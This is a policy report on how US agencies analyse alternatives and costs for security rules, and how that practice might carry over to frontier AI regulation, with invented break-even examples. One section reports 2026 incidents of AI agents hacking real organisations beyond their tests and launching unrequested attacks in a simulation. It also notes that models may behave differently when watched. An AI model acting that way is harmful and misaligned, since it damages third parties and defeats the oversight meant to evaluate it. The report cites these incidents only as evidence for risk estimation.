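CQ's *Graham Leaves OIRA With a Full Job Jar* (2006) reports Graham's views more directly, based on an interview with him on 11 January that year. He said it would be important to examine the Department of Homeland Security's rules more closely, but that the department was new and "we're only starting to develop the science" of projecting terrorist risks and the effectiveness of countermeasures. This is consistent with a lenient test for the time being, though he didn't promise one in the remarks CQ printed.

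CQ also reported that the White House had let most of the department's rules take effect without challenging their methods, because officials thought the country needed them quickly. This is hard to reconcile with OMB's earlier claim of full review, unless the review mostly dealt with coordination between departments and did not examine the economics. Sally Katzen, who had run OIRA under President Clinton, complained that the White House would "wink and blink" at security rules while insisting on cost-benefit analysis for health and safety rules.

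The leniency may already have been ending, since according to Baxter, OMB had begun to examine border rules more closely in 2005. OMB's published position had not changed since 2003, so if OIRA applied a softer test, it did so as a matter of practice rather than published policy.

### The scores for thirteen rules

Belcore and Ellig (2008), in *Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis*, examined all thirteen economically significant rules that the department had made final by the end of 2007. Both worked at Mercatus, the market-oriented centre that later criticised TSA's scanner analysis. They gave each analysis up to five points on each of six criteria:

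- whether it defined the outcome the rule should achieve
- whether it identified a market failure or other systemic problem
- whether it explained why the federal government had to act
- how well it assessed alternatives
- how well it estimated costs
- how well it compared costs with outcomes

These criteria match the six elements in the Mercatus Center's *A Framework for Evaluating Counterterrorism Regulations*. On each criterion, an analysis scored 0 for nothing relevant, 1 for a perfunctory statement, 3 for a reasonably thorough treatment of some aspects, and 5 for a complete treatment of almost everything. The two authors scored the analyses separately, never differed by more than one point on a criterion, and then agreed on a final score.

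| Rule | Final | Cost per year ($ million) | Alternatives (out of 5) | Total (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel documents for air passengers | 2006 | 206 | 3 | 15 |
| Passenger manifests | 2007 | 100 | 3 | 12 |
| Chemical plants | 2007 | 1,360 | 2 | 10 |
| Passenger information system | 2005 | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| Biometric data from visitors | 2004 | Unclear | 2 | 8 |
| Immigration application fees | 2007 | 1,100 | 1 | 8 |
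| Port workers' identity cards | 2007 | 250 | 2 | 6 |
| Vessel security | 2003 | 137 | 0 | 6 |
| Port facility security | 2003 | 540 | 0 | 6 |
| Port area security | 2003 | 48 | 0 | 5 |
| Air cargo | 2006 | 206 | 1 | 5 |
| H-1B work visas | 2005 | 125 | 0 | 4 |
| Disaster loans to local governments | 2005 | Unclear | 0 | 3 |

The analyses scored an average of 7.46 out of 30 overall and 1.15 out of 5 for alternatives. Five did not discuss alternatives. The analyses of the two rules that cost more than $1 billion a year were not much better, scoring 10 and 8. Belcore and Ellig inferred that officials had often chosen an option for other reasons and then used regulatory analysis to estimate its cost.

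The only score of 5 on any criterion went to the cost estimates for the air passengers' travel document rule, a companion to the land-border rule that LaTourrette and Willis studied. The analysts for the air rule estimated how many people would give up trips because of the price of a passport, and used simulations to show the uncertainty.

The chemical plant rule scored better than its published summary would suggest. It got 3 out of 5 for costs because the department's full assessment included the costs of some alternatives and simulations of the total cost. Only one other rule matched that score, and one beat it. Yet CISA later put the cost to the plants 83 per cent lower. A scorecard like this one measures whether an analysis is complete, so an analysis can score well even if its estimates are badly wrong.

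Belcore and Ellig calculate from the department's own estimates that the thirteen rules cost at least $4 billion a year. About $1.2 billion of that comes from the rules on immigration fees and H-1B visas, which have little to do with preventing attacks. Higher fees also mostly transfer money from applicants to the government, and OMB leaves such transfers out of its totals. Without those two rules, and with the chemical plant figure cut by 83 per cent, the total is nearer $1.8 billion. That is still a lot to spend on rules whose alternatives the department had barely examined, and it excludes two other rules that had no clear cost estimate.

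### Whether the scoring favours less regulation

CQ described Mercatus as anti-regulatory and supported by business, and named its director of regulatory studies as a candidate to succeed Graham at OIRA. A reader might reasonably suspect that Mercatus researchers set a test that security rules were bound to fail.

Two of the six criteria concern whether the federal government should act at all. The executive order and OMB's Circular require agencies to address these questions, but Mercatus chose to give each the same weight as the comparison of alternatives. The department scored lowest on these two, averaging 0.77 and 0.54. Leaving them out raises the average from 25 per cent of the available points to 31 per cent, and the same three rules still score highest, so the scores are low even without those criteria.

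The scores also don't reward weak rules. An agency could earn points for alternatives by analysing a stricter option, and Belcore and Ellig didn't judge whether the rules were worthwhile. Any preference for less regulation is more likely to have influenced their recommendations, which were for more economists, more time and more analysis before the department acted. If a rule is good, delaying it postpones its benefits, and the scorecard doesn't measure that loss.

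A larger weakness is that they scored no other department. They cited Hahn and Dudley, who found that analyses of 74 environmental rules contained about 40 per cent of the items on a different checklist. That checklist records whether an item is present, whereas the Mercatus scores reflect how well the analysis handles it, so the gap between Hahn and Dudley's 40 per cent and the Mercatus figure of 25 per cent is poor evidence that analyses of security rules were worse than others.

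### What agencies consider before they publish

Published analyses may understate how much an agency has thought about its options. Carrigan and Shapiro (2021) investigated this in *Developing Regulatory Alternatives through Early Input*, written for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. They reviewed 25 economically significant rules issued between early 2015 and mid-2019, under Presidents Obama and Trump, and held semi-structured interviews with current and former officials from several agencies in five departments.

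In the draft of their report, Carrigan and Shapiro found that agencies almost always consider alternatives, especially for new or complicated problems, and do so long before they publish a proposal. Most of the ideas come from outside the agency, through advance notices, advisory groups and regular meetings with interested parties. Public comments on a proposal rarely contain an option the agency hasn't already considered.

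Little of this reaches the published documents. Alternatives appear mostly in the regulatory impact analysis, and even there the agency may give only a limited assessment of "somewhat unrealistic options". The published options may therefore not be the ones officials seriously debated, and a low Mercatus score may partly reflect poor disclosure.

The interviews can't establish how often that happens. Officials were describing their own work, and few would volunteer that they had never considered an alternative. The interviewers didn't ask about particular rules, though some officials brought up examples, so the officials' accounts can't be systematically checked against the analyses of the same rules. Carrigan and Shapiro also counted any change in strictness as an alternative, an easy standard to meet. In The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Early, Transparent Consideration of Regulatory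 Alternatives*, they acknowledged that most earlier academic work had found that agencies often don't seriously consider other policies. The study also covered rulemaking in general, where Congress may leave agencies more choice than it did for chemical plants.

An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to publish reasonable options it rejected, because they may help the other side. Carrigan and Shapiro suggested that Congress make clear that discussing realistic alternatives counts as evidence that an agency did not act arbitrarily. This would do little for an agency like TSA, which had already won its scanner case with a thin comparison of options.

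The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted a recommendation on early input in 2021, as its *Adoption of Recommendations* records. Its advice, which agencies can ignore, is to explain in the text accompanying a rule how they sought early input and how they analysed the reasonable alternatives that input produced.

### Deadlines, mandates, secrecy and missing data

Agencies often blame deadlines for thin analysis, and the Mercatus scores seem to support that explanation. Seven of the thirteen rules began as interim final rules, usually because Congress wanted them quickly. Those seven averaged 0.57 out of 5 for alternatives, compared with 1.83 for the other six, and received all five of the zeroes.

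The pattern is weaker than it looks. Three of the zeroes went to companion rules that the Coast Guard issued in July 2003, two months before OMB published its Circular. The other two went to rules on disaster loans and visas, which had no statutory deadline, but Congress had left the department almost nothing to decide. The chemical plant rule had the third-highest total despite its six-month deadline. Belcore and Ellig suggested that asking for comments in advance had helped. CISA concluded that the deadline had harmed that rule's cost estimates. Deadlines probably harm cost estimates more than they harm an agency's ability to name other options.

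Staffing may matter as much as time. In an informal survey in early 2008, Belcore and Ellig counted about ten economists working on regulatory analysis at the department, compared with 200 economists at the Environmental Protection Agency. Their count excludes contractors, though CBP, which was responsible for the two highest-scoring analyses, used outside consultants such as Baxter.

Agencies also point out that Congress has often made the choice for them. In 2005 CBP gave this as its reason for limiting the options it considered for the passenger information system. But OMB asks agencies to estimate what a legal constraint costs, and the analysis of port workers' identity cards shows that they can. The cards would cost $1,257 million in total. Having each port facility check its own workers would have cost $326 million, but the statute ruled it out. The analysts named two features that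 only the cards offered but didn't estimate their value. Even so, Congress could see from the comparison that its instructions added $931 million to the cost.

Secrecy can explain why TSA withheld its figures on how well scanners work, but not why it never published the cost of swabbing passengers for explosives.

The lack of data is the most persuasive part of the defence on benefits, because nobody could have told the department how likely an attack on a port was. But an agency can list other options and estimate their costs without knowing that probability, and the Coast Guard's three analyses did not even discuss alternatives.

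Evidence on effectiveness is also sometimes available. After 2001, federal employees replaced private contractors at airport checkpoints, except at five airports in a pilot programme. Covert tests found that the federal screeners were no better than the earlier contractors at stopping prohibited items. Two studies of the pilot, one by GAO and one by a consultancy working for TSA, found no evidence that private screeners did worse than federal ones. The studies measured screening performance, not attacks prevented, but they compared two options that were both in use, and their general conclusions became public.

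### Whether better analysis changed a rule

None of these studies shows that better analysis changed a security rule. Belcore and Ellig read only published documents, and said that internal analysis, or questions raised in discussion, might have greatly improved the rules without appearing in those documents. Their scores also can't show whether the rule that scored 15 points turned out better than the one that scored 3.

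The officials whom Carrigan and Shapiro interviewed all said that considering alternatives leads to better rules. Their agreement is some evidence for this, since they also admitted that considering alternatives takes time. But they were giving an opinion, and the study did not measure how good the rules were.

According to CQ, the White House claimed that its approach had cut the yearly growth in regulatory costs by 68 per cent since 2001, compared with the previous twenty years, while raising net benefits. That figure covers all regulation. Issuing fewer costly rules would also have slowed the growth in costs, whatever the quality of the analysis.

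TSA's abandoned programme for large private aircraft is the closest example of analysis changing a security rule. But TSA cited the public comments as well as its own cost and benefit estimates, and nobody can tell which mattered more.

Comparing the rule an agency chose with the options it favoured before its economists reported would give better evidence, but researchers would have trouble getting it. Graham encouraged agencies to consult OIRA early, while still writing their rules, and CQ noted that those discussions were not public. By the time a rule arrived for formal review, OIRA and the agency had often already decided what would happen to it.

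## How an agency would probably compare options for frontier AI

The closest federal precedent for a safety rule on frontier AI is a reporting requirement that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. Its analysis is very thin, but CISA's 2024 proposal on reporting cyber incidents has a much fuller one. These proposals and the older security rules make several of the steps an agency would take fairly predictable, though neither proposal shows how an agency would compare stricter AI rules.

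### The Commerce Department's reporting proposal

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to collect information about "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable AI models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. BIS based its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence.

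A company would have to notify BIS if it was training a model using more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months. Anyone acquiring a computing cluster would also have to notify BIS if a fast enough network linked its machines and the cluster could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that theoretical speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Companies would file every quarter. BIS would then send questions about training plans, security, who owns the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and safety test results, and companies would have 30 days to answer.

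The training-compute threshold determines which companies the rule covers. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded it, and that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less compute. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have been an obvious stricter option. BIS invited comments on the thresholds but did not estimate how many companies a lower one would add.

BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined but gave no dollar figure. At $86 an hour, the rate CISA used for staff filling in its incident reports, that is about $430,000 a year. Even at ten times that rate, the cost would be far below the $100 million at which a full analysis becomes mandatory. BIS had surveyed the leading developers in January 2024, so it may have had some basis for its estimate, but it did not explain the estimate in the notice.

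BIS said the government would learn which models were secure and reliable enough for defence suppliers, and which could help an enemy or a terrorist build weapons. It did not quantify these benefits or estimate how much this knowledge would reduce any risk. It asked for alternatives to quarterly filing but did not estimate the cost of any, and it noted that the executive order determined much of what companies had to report.

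President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposal. In February 2026 a public tracker still showed no final rule matching the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A tracker is weak evidence of a rule's status, but the proposal seems unlikely to go further in its original form.

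### The cyber incident reporting proposal

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It requires companies in critical sectors to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the rule would cover and what the reports should contain.

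In its April 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, or about $245 million a year (with a range of $225 million to $415 million). The government would bear almost half of the total, and industry would bear $1.44 billion. Industry would spend $1.06 billion of that on reading the rule, because millions of firms would have to find out whether it applied to them, and only $79 million on filling in the reports.

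CISA said that no comparable programme existed from which to predict the number of reports, but it based some of its time estimates on its own chemical plant programme. It assumed six hours of record-keeping for each report because the chemical programme assumed six hours a month, and ten minutes for a call to the help desk, the figure the chemical programme had used. An agency estimating the costs of an AI rule could well borrow from CIRCIA in the same way.

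The main choice was how many companies to cover. *CISA considers alternatives to proposed mandatory incident reporting rule* (Inside Cybersecurity, 2024) reports that CISA's preliminary impact analysis covers 316,244 companies and explores alternatives. In the proposal, CISA argued that cutting the number enough to save the government much money would defeat the purpose of the law. It also broke down industry's cost by the criterion that brings a company under the rule, such as $205 million for communications providers and $231 million for suppliers to the Defense Department. As with the tiers of chemical plants, these figures show roughly what leaving a group out would save, but CISA gives no matching figure for the warnings the government would lose.

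CISA compared requiring companies to keep their data for two or three years after an incident. It thought any period in that range would serve the purpose, and chose two years to limit the cost. It expected about 18,000 reports a year and storage costs of $1,000 a year for each, which implies that a third year would add roughly $110 million by 2033, or 4 per cent of the rule's total cost. The third year would help any investigations that still needed the data by then, but CISA did not estimate this benefit.

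CISA described the benefits in words but had better evidence for them than most security agencies. It cited research by Bitsight, a security firm, which found that companies were nearly five times as likely to fix a software flaw quickly if CISA had issued an alert about it. CISA may publicise flaws that companies would have fixed quickly anyway, but the study is still some evidence that alerts speed up fixes, which is one of the steps between a report and a prevented attack.

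CISA then used break-even analysis. A rough version is easy to construct, because cybercrime is common enough for people to estimate its total cost. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* puts that cost at over $450 billion for the United States in 2024. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented about one dollar in every 1,800 of those losses. Much of this crime falls on people and firms outside the critical sectors, so the rule would have to prevent a somewhat larger share of the losses within them. Nobody has a comparable total for the harm from frontier AI.

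CISA missed the statute's deadline of October 2025. Many commenters on its proposal had asked for a narrower, less burdensome rule, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. In February 2026 CISA announced meetings to hear more about "refining the scope and burden", according to Mondaq's *CISA Announces Town Halls Seeking Input On CIRCIA Implementation* (2026). More than 1,200 people took part in June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to OIRA on 1 October, and OIRA was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The normal 90-day review period ends on 30 December. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early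 2027.

### The likely steps

Congress or the President would probably make the main choice before any economist began work. Congress did so for chemical plants, dangerous pathogens and cyber incidents, and President Biden did so for AI reporting. The main exception is TSA, which had bought its scanners before it wrote the rule. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) argues that it is normal for the main choice to come before the analysis. It says that agencies set their agendas for legal and political reasons, and that the alternatives they discuss with OIRA are usually minor revisions of a rule they have already decided to write. Livermore thinks this works especially badly for catastrophes, including those that AI might cause, because the worst mistake is often to do nothing, and nobody has to analyse that decision.

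The options would then differ mostly in scope. An agency could vary the computing threshold, the number of developers covered, the list of dangerous capabilities to test for, or how often companies report. These variations are easy to describe, and the agency can estimate their costs by multiplication. A statute would normally have settled the form of the rule, so the agency would be less likely to compare licensing with liability or compulsory insurance, even though OMB asks agencies in its Circular to consider market instruments.

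To estimate costs, the agency would rely on its staff's judgement, borrowed figures and whatever developers told it. Such estimates can be badly wrong. CISA's later estimate of what the chemical plant rule cost plants was 83 per cent lower than the original. For AI, the agency could instead underestimate costs if it counted little more than the hours developers' staff spend on forms, which are easy to count, and missed the cost of a delayed product.

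The agency's treatment of benefits depends on the rule's cost. A reporting rule as low-cost as the Commerce proposal might contain no comparison. For a rule costing more than $100 million a year, the agency would most likely describe the benefits in words and add a break-even calculation, as CISA did in 2024 and TSA did after commenters asked for one. But the agency might skip the calculation, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has often described benefits only in words.

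### An invented example

Suppose an agency is considering three packages of rules for frontier AI developers, each of which includes the one before it. Under "reporting", developers tell the government about large training runs, safety tests and serious incidents. "Testing" adds independent tests before release and better protection of model weights. "Licensing" adds government approval before each release. As in the earlier break-even examples, each step must reduce the risk of disaster by at least its extra cost divided by the loss from one disaster. All the figures here are invented.

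| Package | Cost per year | Extra cost of the step | Reduction needed if a disaster costs $10 billion | Reduction needed if a disaster costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 1 percentage point | 0.01 points |
| Testing | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | 4 points | 0.04 points |
| Licensing | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | 45 points | 0.45 points |

If a disaster would cost $10 billion, the step to licensing must lower its yearly probability by 45 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one such disaster about every two years. Anyone who thinks the yearly probability is below 45 per cent must reject that step, however well licensing works. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the same step must prevent one about every 220 years, which many people would find plausible. An agency could therefore make licensing look absurd or reasonable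 by choosing the scenario, without changing its assumptions about the rule.

Like the nuclear example for the border rule, the table does not account for how likely each disaster is. The loss in the larger scenario is 100 times as great, so that scenario is more favorable to the rule unless the rule prevents the larger disasters less than one-hundredth as often as it prevents the smaller ones.

An agency that tests the scenarios separately can also reject a package whose combined benefits cover its cost. Suppose the step to licensing would lower the yearly probability of the $10 billion disaster by 5 percentage points and that of the $1 trillion disaster by 0.4 percentage points. It would fail both tests in the table. But the two reductions are worth $0.5 billion and $4 billion a year, which together exactly cover the step's yearly cost of $4.5 billion.

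The agency could do better by estimating how well each package works, as Stewart and Mueller did for aircraft hijacking. Suppose reporting removes 20 per cent of the expected yearly loss, testing 50 per cent and licensing 60 per cent. The best choice then depends only on how large that expected loss would be without a rule.

| Expected yearly loss without a rule | Package with the highest net benefit |
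|---|---|
| Below $0.5 billion | None |
| $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion | Reporting |
| $1.3 billion to $45 billion | Testing |
| Above $45 billion | Licensing |

A $10 billion disaster with a 2 per cent chance each year gives an expected annual loss of $0.2 billion, so no package is worth its cost. For a $1 trillion disaster, testing is best if the annual chance is 0.2 per cent (an expected loss of $2 billion), and licensing is best if it is 5 per cent ($50 billion). The choice of scenario still matters, but testing is best across a more than thirtyfold range of expected losses, so an official could defend choosing it without knowing the probability precisely. However, the result depends on the three percentages, which no agency has estimated.

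### When the scenario is human extinction

Some economists also count the risk that AI kills everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life that agencies already use, about $10 million. At that value, people would each pay $100,000, more than a year of US output per person, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death.

Jones models a society that chooses how much of its income to consume and how much to spend on making AI safer. At the best level of spending:

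s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

In this equation, s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years of average consumption, with each American consuming about $56,000 a year. With what Jones considers cautious values, a 1 per cent risk and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

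Jones's full model gives much higher figures. In the main case, the risk is 1 per cent over a decade and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Counting only people alive today, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, including risks between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones gave 1 per cent of GDP as the minimum, which is more than $310 billion a year and over 60 times the cost of the licensing package above.

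In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best amount falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective. Jones has no measurements of effectiveness, so he assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99 per cent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. The 8.1 per cent depends heavily on that assumption. Break-even analysis has the same gap, because nobody has shown how much risk a given safety measure removes.

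The size of the risk is also a matter of judgement. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of the existential risk were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophes. They rely partly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over a century, which is about 1 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. They call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use, and note that researchers' answers in one earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes of wording. But they reply that the conclusion often holds as long as the risk is above some low value. This is a fair reply, since recommended spending in Jones's model is still 8.3 per cent of GDP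 if the risk is halved.

If an agency applied this reasoning to the invented packages, it could approve almost anything. The step to licensing would cost about $13 a year for each American. At $10 million a life, it breaks even if it lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by 1.3 in a million. But a rule with the opposite purpose could pass as easily. Jones mentions work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggesting that faster growth may be safer because it shortens the dangerous period. With a loss this large, the agency's main problem is showing that a rule reduces the risk at all, and the break-even figure doesn't help with that.

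An agency would probably avoid the extinction scenario for its main calculation. Earlier analyses used losses from events such as the Oklahoma City bombing or the destruction of one airliner. For AI, the nearest equivalents would be a large cyberattack or a pandemic. A pandemic scenario would favour stricter rules much more than a cyberattack scenario would. Jones puts the US economic loss from Covid-19 at nearly 4 per cent of GDP, which would be more than $1.2 trillion today, not counting deaths.

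### Where frontier AI differs from the precedents

With at most a few dozen developers to regulate, the agency could ask each one what every option would cost, instead of guessing as the department did for chemical plants. The main expense under CIRCIA, which comes from millions of firms reading the rule, would almost disappear. But the developers would know why the agency was asking and could exaggerate their costs, and outsiders could not easily check the answers. BIS promised to keep companies' reports confidential, and with so few companies, even a published total might reveal information about one of them.

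The largest cost of a strict rule would probably be delay. If a year's new models are worth $100 billion more to their users than the models they replace, holding them back for a month would cost about $8 billion, more than the $5 billion assumed for licensing. Agencies have a poor record of counting such costs. The Department of Homeland Security left changes in production out of its chemical plant estimate, and HHS put no value on the research that its pathogen controls discouraged. An AI analysis that counted only paperwork and testing would greatly understate the cost of the strictest option.

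Economists disagree about how much risk these lost benefits could justify. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, and finds that even then society should develop it only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. In an earlier paper, Jones found that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. If delay postpones cures, more people will die of disease, so an agency that valued the lives saved by caution would also have to value the lives lost to delay.

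Most security agencies have dealt with attackers, but an AI model can also do harm that nobody intended. BIS's definition covered both models that could help non-experts make biological weapons and models that could escape human control by deception. The distinction affects the comparison of options because a rule that stops American developers from helping an attacker may lose some of its benefit if the attacker turns to a foreign model or one that anyone can download. Preventing an accident in one laboratory does not shift it to another. But an agency can't estimate the chance of such an accident as engineers do for a reactor, because an AI model has no parts with failure rates to combine.

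AI also changes faster than agencies write rules. The CIRCIA rule reached OIRA's final review four and a half years after Congress passed the law. Shulman and Thornley cite research finding that the computing used to train AI models was doubling every six months. At that pace, it would grow about 500-fold in four and a half years. A threshold that covers no existing model when an agency proposes it could cover many by the time the rule takes effect. BIS planned to update its thresholds, so it was choosing between ways of revising the rule, and an analysis of a single fixed threshold would leave that choice out.

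### What the 2026 incidents add

An agency writing an AI rule today would have some incidents to study, whereas the economists who analysed the chemical plant rule had no attacks on American plants from which to estimate a probability. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been testing the agents' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The developer Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity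 tests*).

These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can cause unauthorised harm outside a test, and that leading developers' own precautions sometimes fail. They are much weaker evidence about disasters. The developers had set the agents hacking tasks, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often agents would attack anyone in ordinary use. The number of incidents made public also depends on how hard companies look for them and what they choose to disclose.

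To use small incidents to estimate the chance of a $10 billion disaster, an agency would have to assume how quickly incidents become rarer as their cost rises. Suppose one $10 million incident happens every year. If each tenfold increase in cost makes an incident ten times rarer, the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster is 0.1 per cent. If it makes an incident only three times rarer, the chance is 3.7 per cent. Even the reporting package fails against that disaster on the first assumption, because it must lower the yearly chance by a full percentage point to pass. On the second, it could pass if it prevented about a quarter of such disasters. An agency could not tell which assumption is right from a handful of incidents over a few months.

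Tests of AI models may help more in comparing options. In a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests. Running the same test with a safeguard on and then off would show how much that safeguard reduces the behaviour. TSA had comparable tests for its scanners but kept the results secret. The main weakness of such tests is that a model may behave differently when watched, and Shulman and Thornley cite a recorded case of an AI system doing so.

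### State laws and the White House accord in the baseline

Federal rules would add to precautions that already exist. California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, April 2026). Both laws require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

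The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that leaving earlier orders and voluntary measures out of the baseline raised the cost of one rule by half. The difference could be larger for an AI rule. Suppose that state laws and the accord would lead developers to spend $0.3 billion of the testing package's $0.5 billion a year anyway. The rule then costs only $0.2 billion a year, and to justify that cost, the whole package has to cut the risk of a $10 billion disaster by 2 percentage points instead of 5. But the agency also has to leave the protection that the $0.3 billion buys out of the rule's benefits. Otherwise, the rule would look much better than it is.

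It is harder to decide how much of the accord belongs in the baseline. An agency could ask the AI developers what they are doing, as the Commission asked nuclear plants, but their answers might soon be out of date. Jones told Gilson that the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to keep racing whatever the others do. A company under that pressure could drop an expensive safeguard. If there were a 40 per cent chance that developers would abandon the measures behind that $0.3 billion, only $0.18 billion of it would belong in the baseline, along with 60 per cent of the protection. Much of the rule's value would then come from making companies keep promises they had already made.

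Congress could also pass a federal law that replaces the state laws. The agency would then compare its options with a baseline in which developers comply with several states' rules at once, so it could report a net saving from a single, weaker federal rule. Whether that saving was worthwhile would depend on how much protection the state laws had provided, and an agency that described benefits only in words would have no figure for that protection to compare with the saving.

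## How a frontier AI analysis would probably be received

If an agency proposed a frontier AI rule, described its benefits mostly in words and added a break-even calculation, OIRA would review the analysis first. Developers and researchers would comment on it, a court might examine it, and Congress could replace the rule regardless of the analysis. Security agencies have published many similar analyses, and the reactions to them are the best guide to how each audience would respond.

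### OIRA and the White House

OIRA would probably clear the analysis if the President wanted the rule. Most economically significant rules get through with incomplete numbers. Cecot and Hahn looked at 167 such rules from 2015 to 2018 and found only 37 whose analyses quantified at least some costs and some benefits. According to Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, agencies withdraw about 6 per cent of the rules OIRA reviews, and it returns fewer than 1 per cent. After 9/11, OIRA reportedly applied a softer test to security rules. Bridget Dooling, a former OIRA official, wrote in 2021 that the staff call it "getting rolled" when politics overrides their objections.

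Three lawyers familiar with rulemaking described the process in interviews in May and June 2024. One, who worked for a federal agency, said that cost-benefit analysis had almost always been an afterthought in the two departments they knew. A former OIRA adviser said that the office often adjusts how strict a narrow technical rule is because the analysis supports a change, but that the analysis of a broad rule with vague aims rarely gives it grounds to do so. Frontier AI rules would probably be broad, though that depends on the statute.

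This evidence suggests that cost-benefit analysis alone is unlikely to stop a frontier AI rule. But it comes from only three interviews, and the lawyers gave them during Biden's presidency. The interviews also don't show whether an agency's own economists might persuade it to weaken a rule before OIRA sees it.

President Trump's White House prefers voluntary measures. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The President called the September accord "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If an agency sent OIRA a mandatory rule against the President's wishes, the missing benefit figures would be a convenient reason to return it. OIRA has used weak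 analysis as a reason to return rules before. In 2001, the year John Graham took over, it returned 14 rules with public letters explaining their flaws.

The cap on regulatory costs is another obstacle. President Trump imposed a milder version in his first term, and GAO found in 2021 that it had changed little at the five agencies it studied. Three of them had not postponed any rules because of it. But the Coast Guard had set aside 13 projects that would otherwise have gone ahead, so a cap can delay a security agency's work.

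A narrow reporting rule might still be adopted. President Trump has set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report in early 2027. Under its charter, the group will consider whether AI developers should have to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also consider the consequences of excessive regulation.

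The administration has also shown that it will issue binding rules on AI computing when the concern is China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is weak evidence of how OIRA would treat a safety rule for American companies.

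### Developers, their critics and researchers

The largest developers would probably support a federal rule in principle and dispute its details. In September 2026 OpenAI, which had resisted regulation, called for mandatory national requirements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company proposed common tests, independent assessments, stronger cyber security and incident reporting, but only for the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

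Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in late November. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from Hot Air, his principles for legislation include risk assessments before training and government power to block a model's training as well as its release. He also wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

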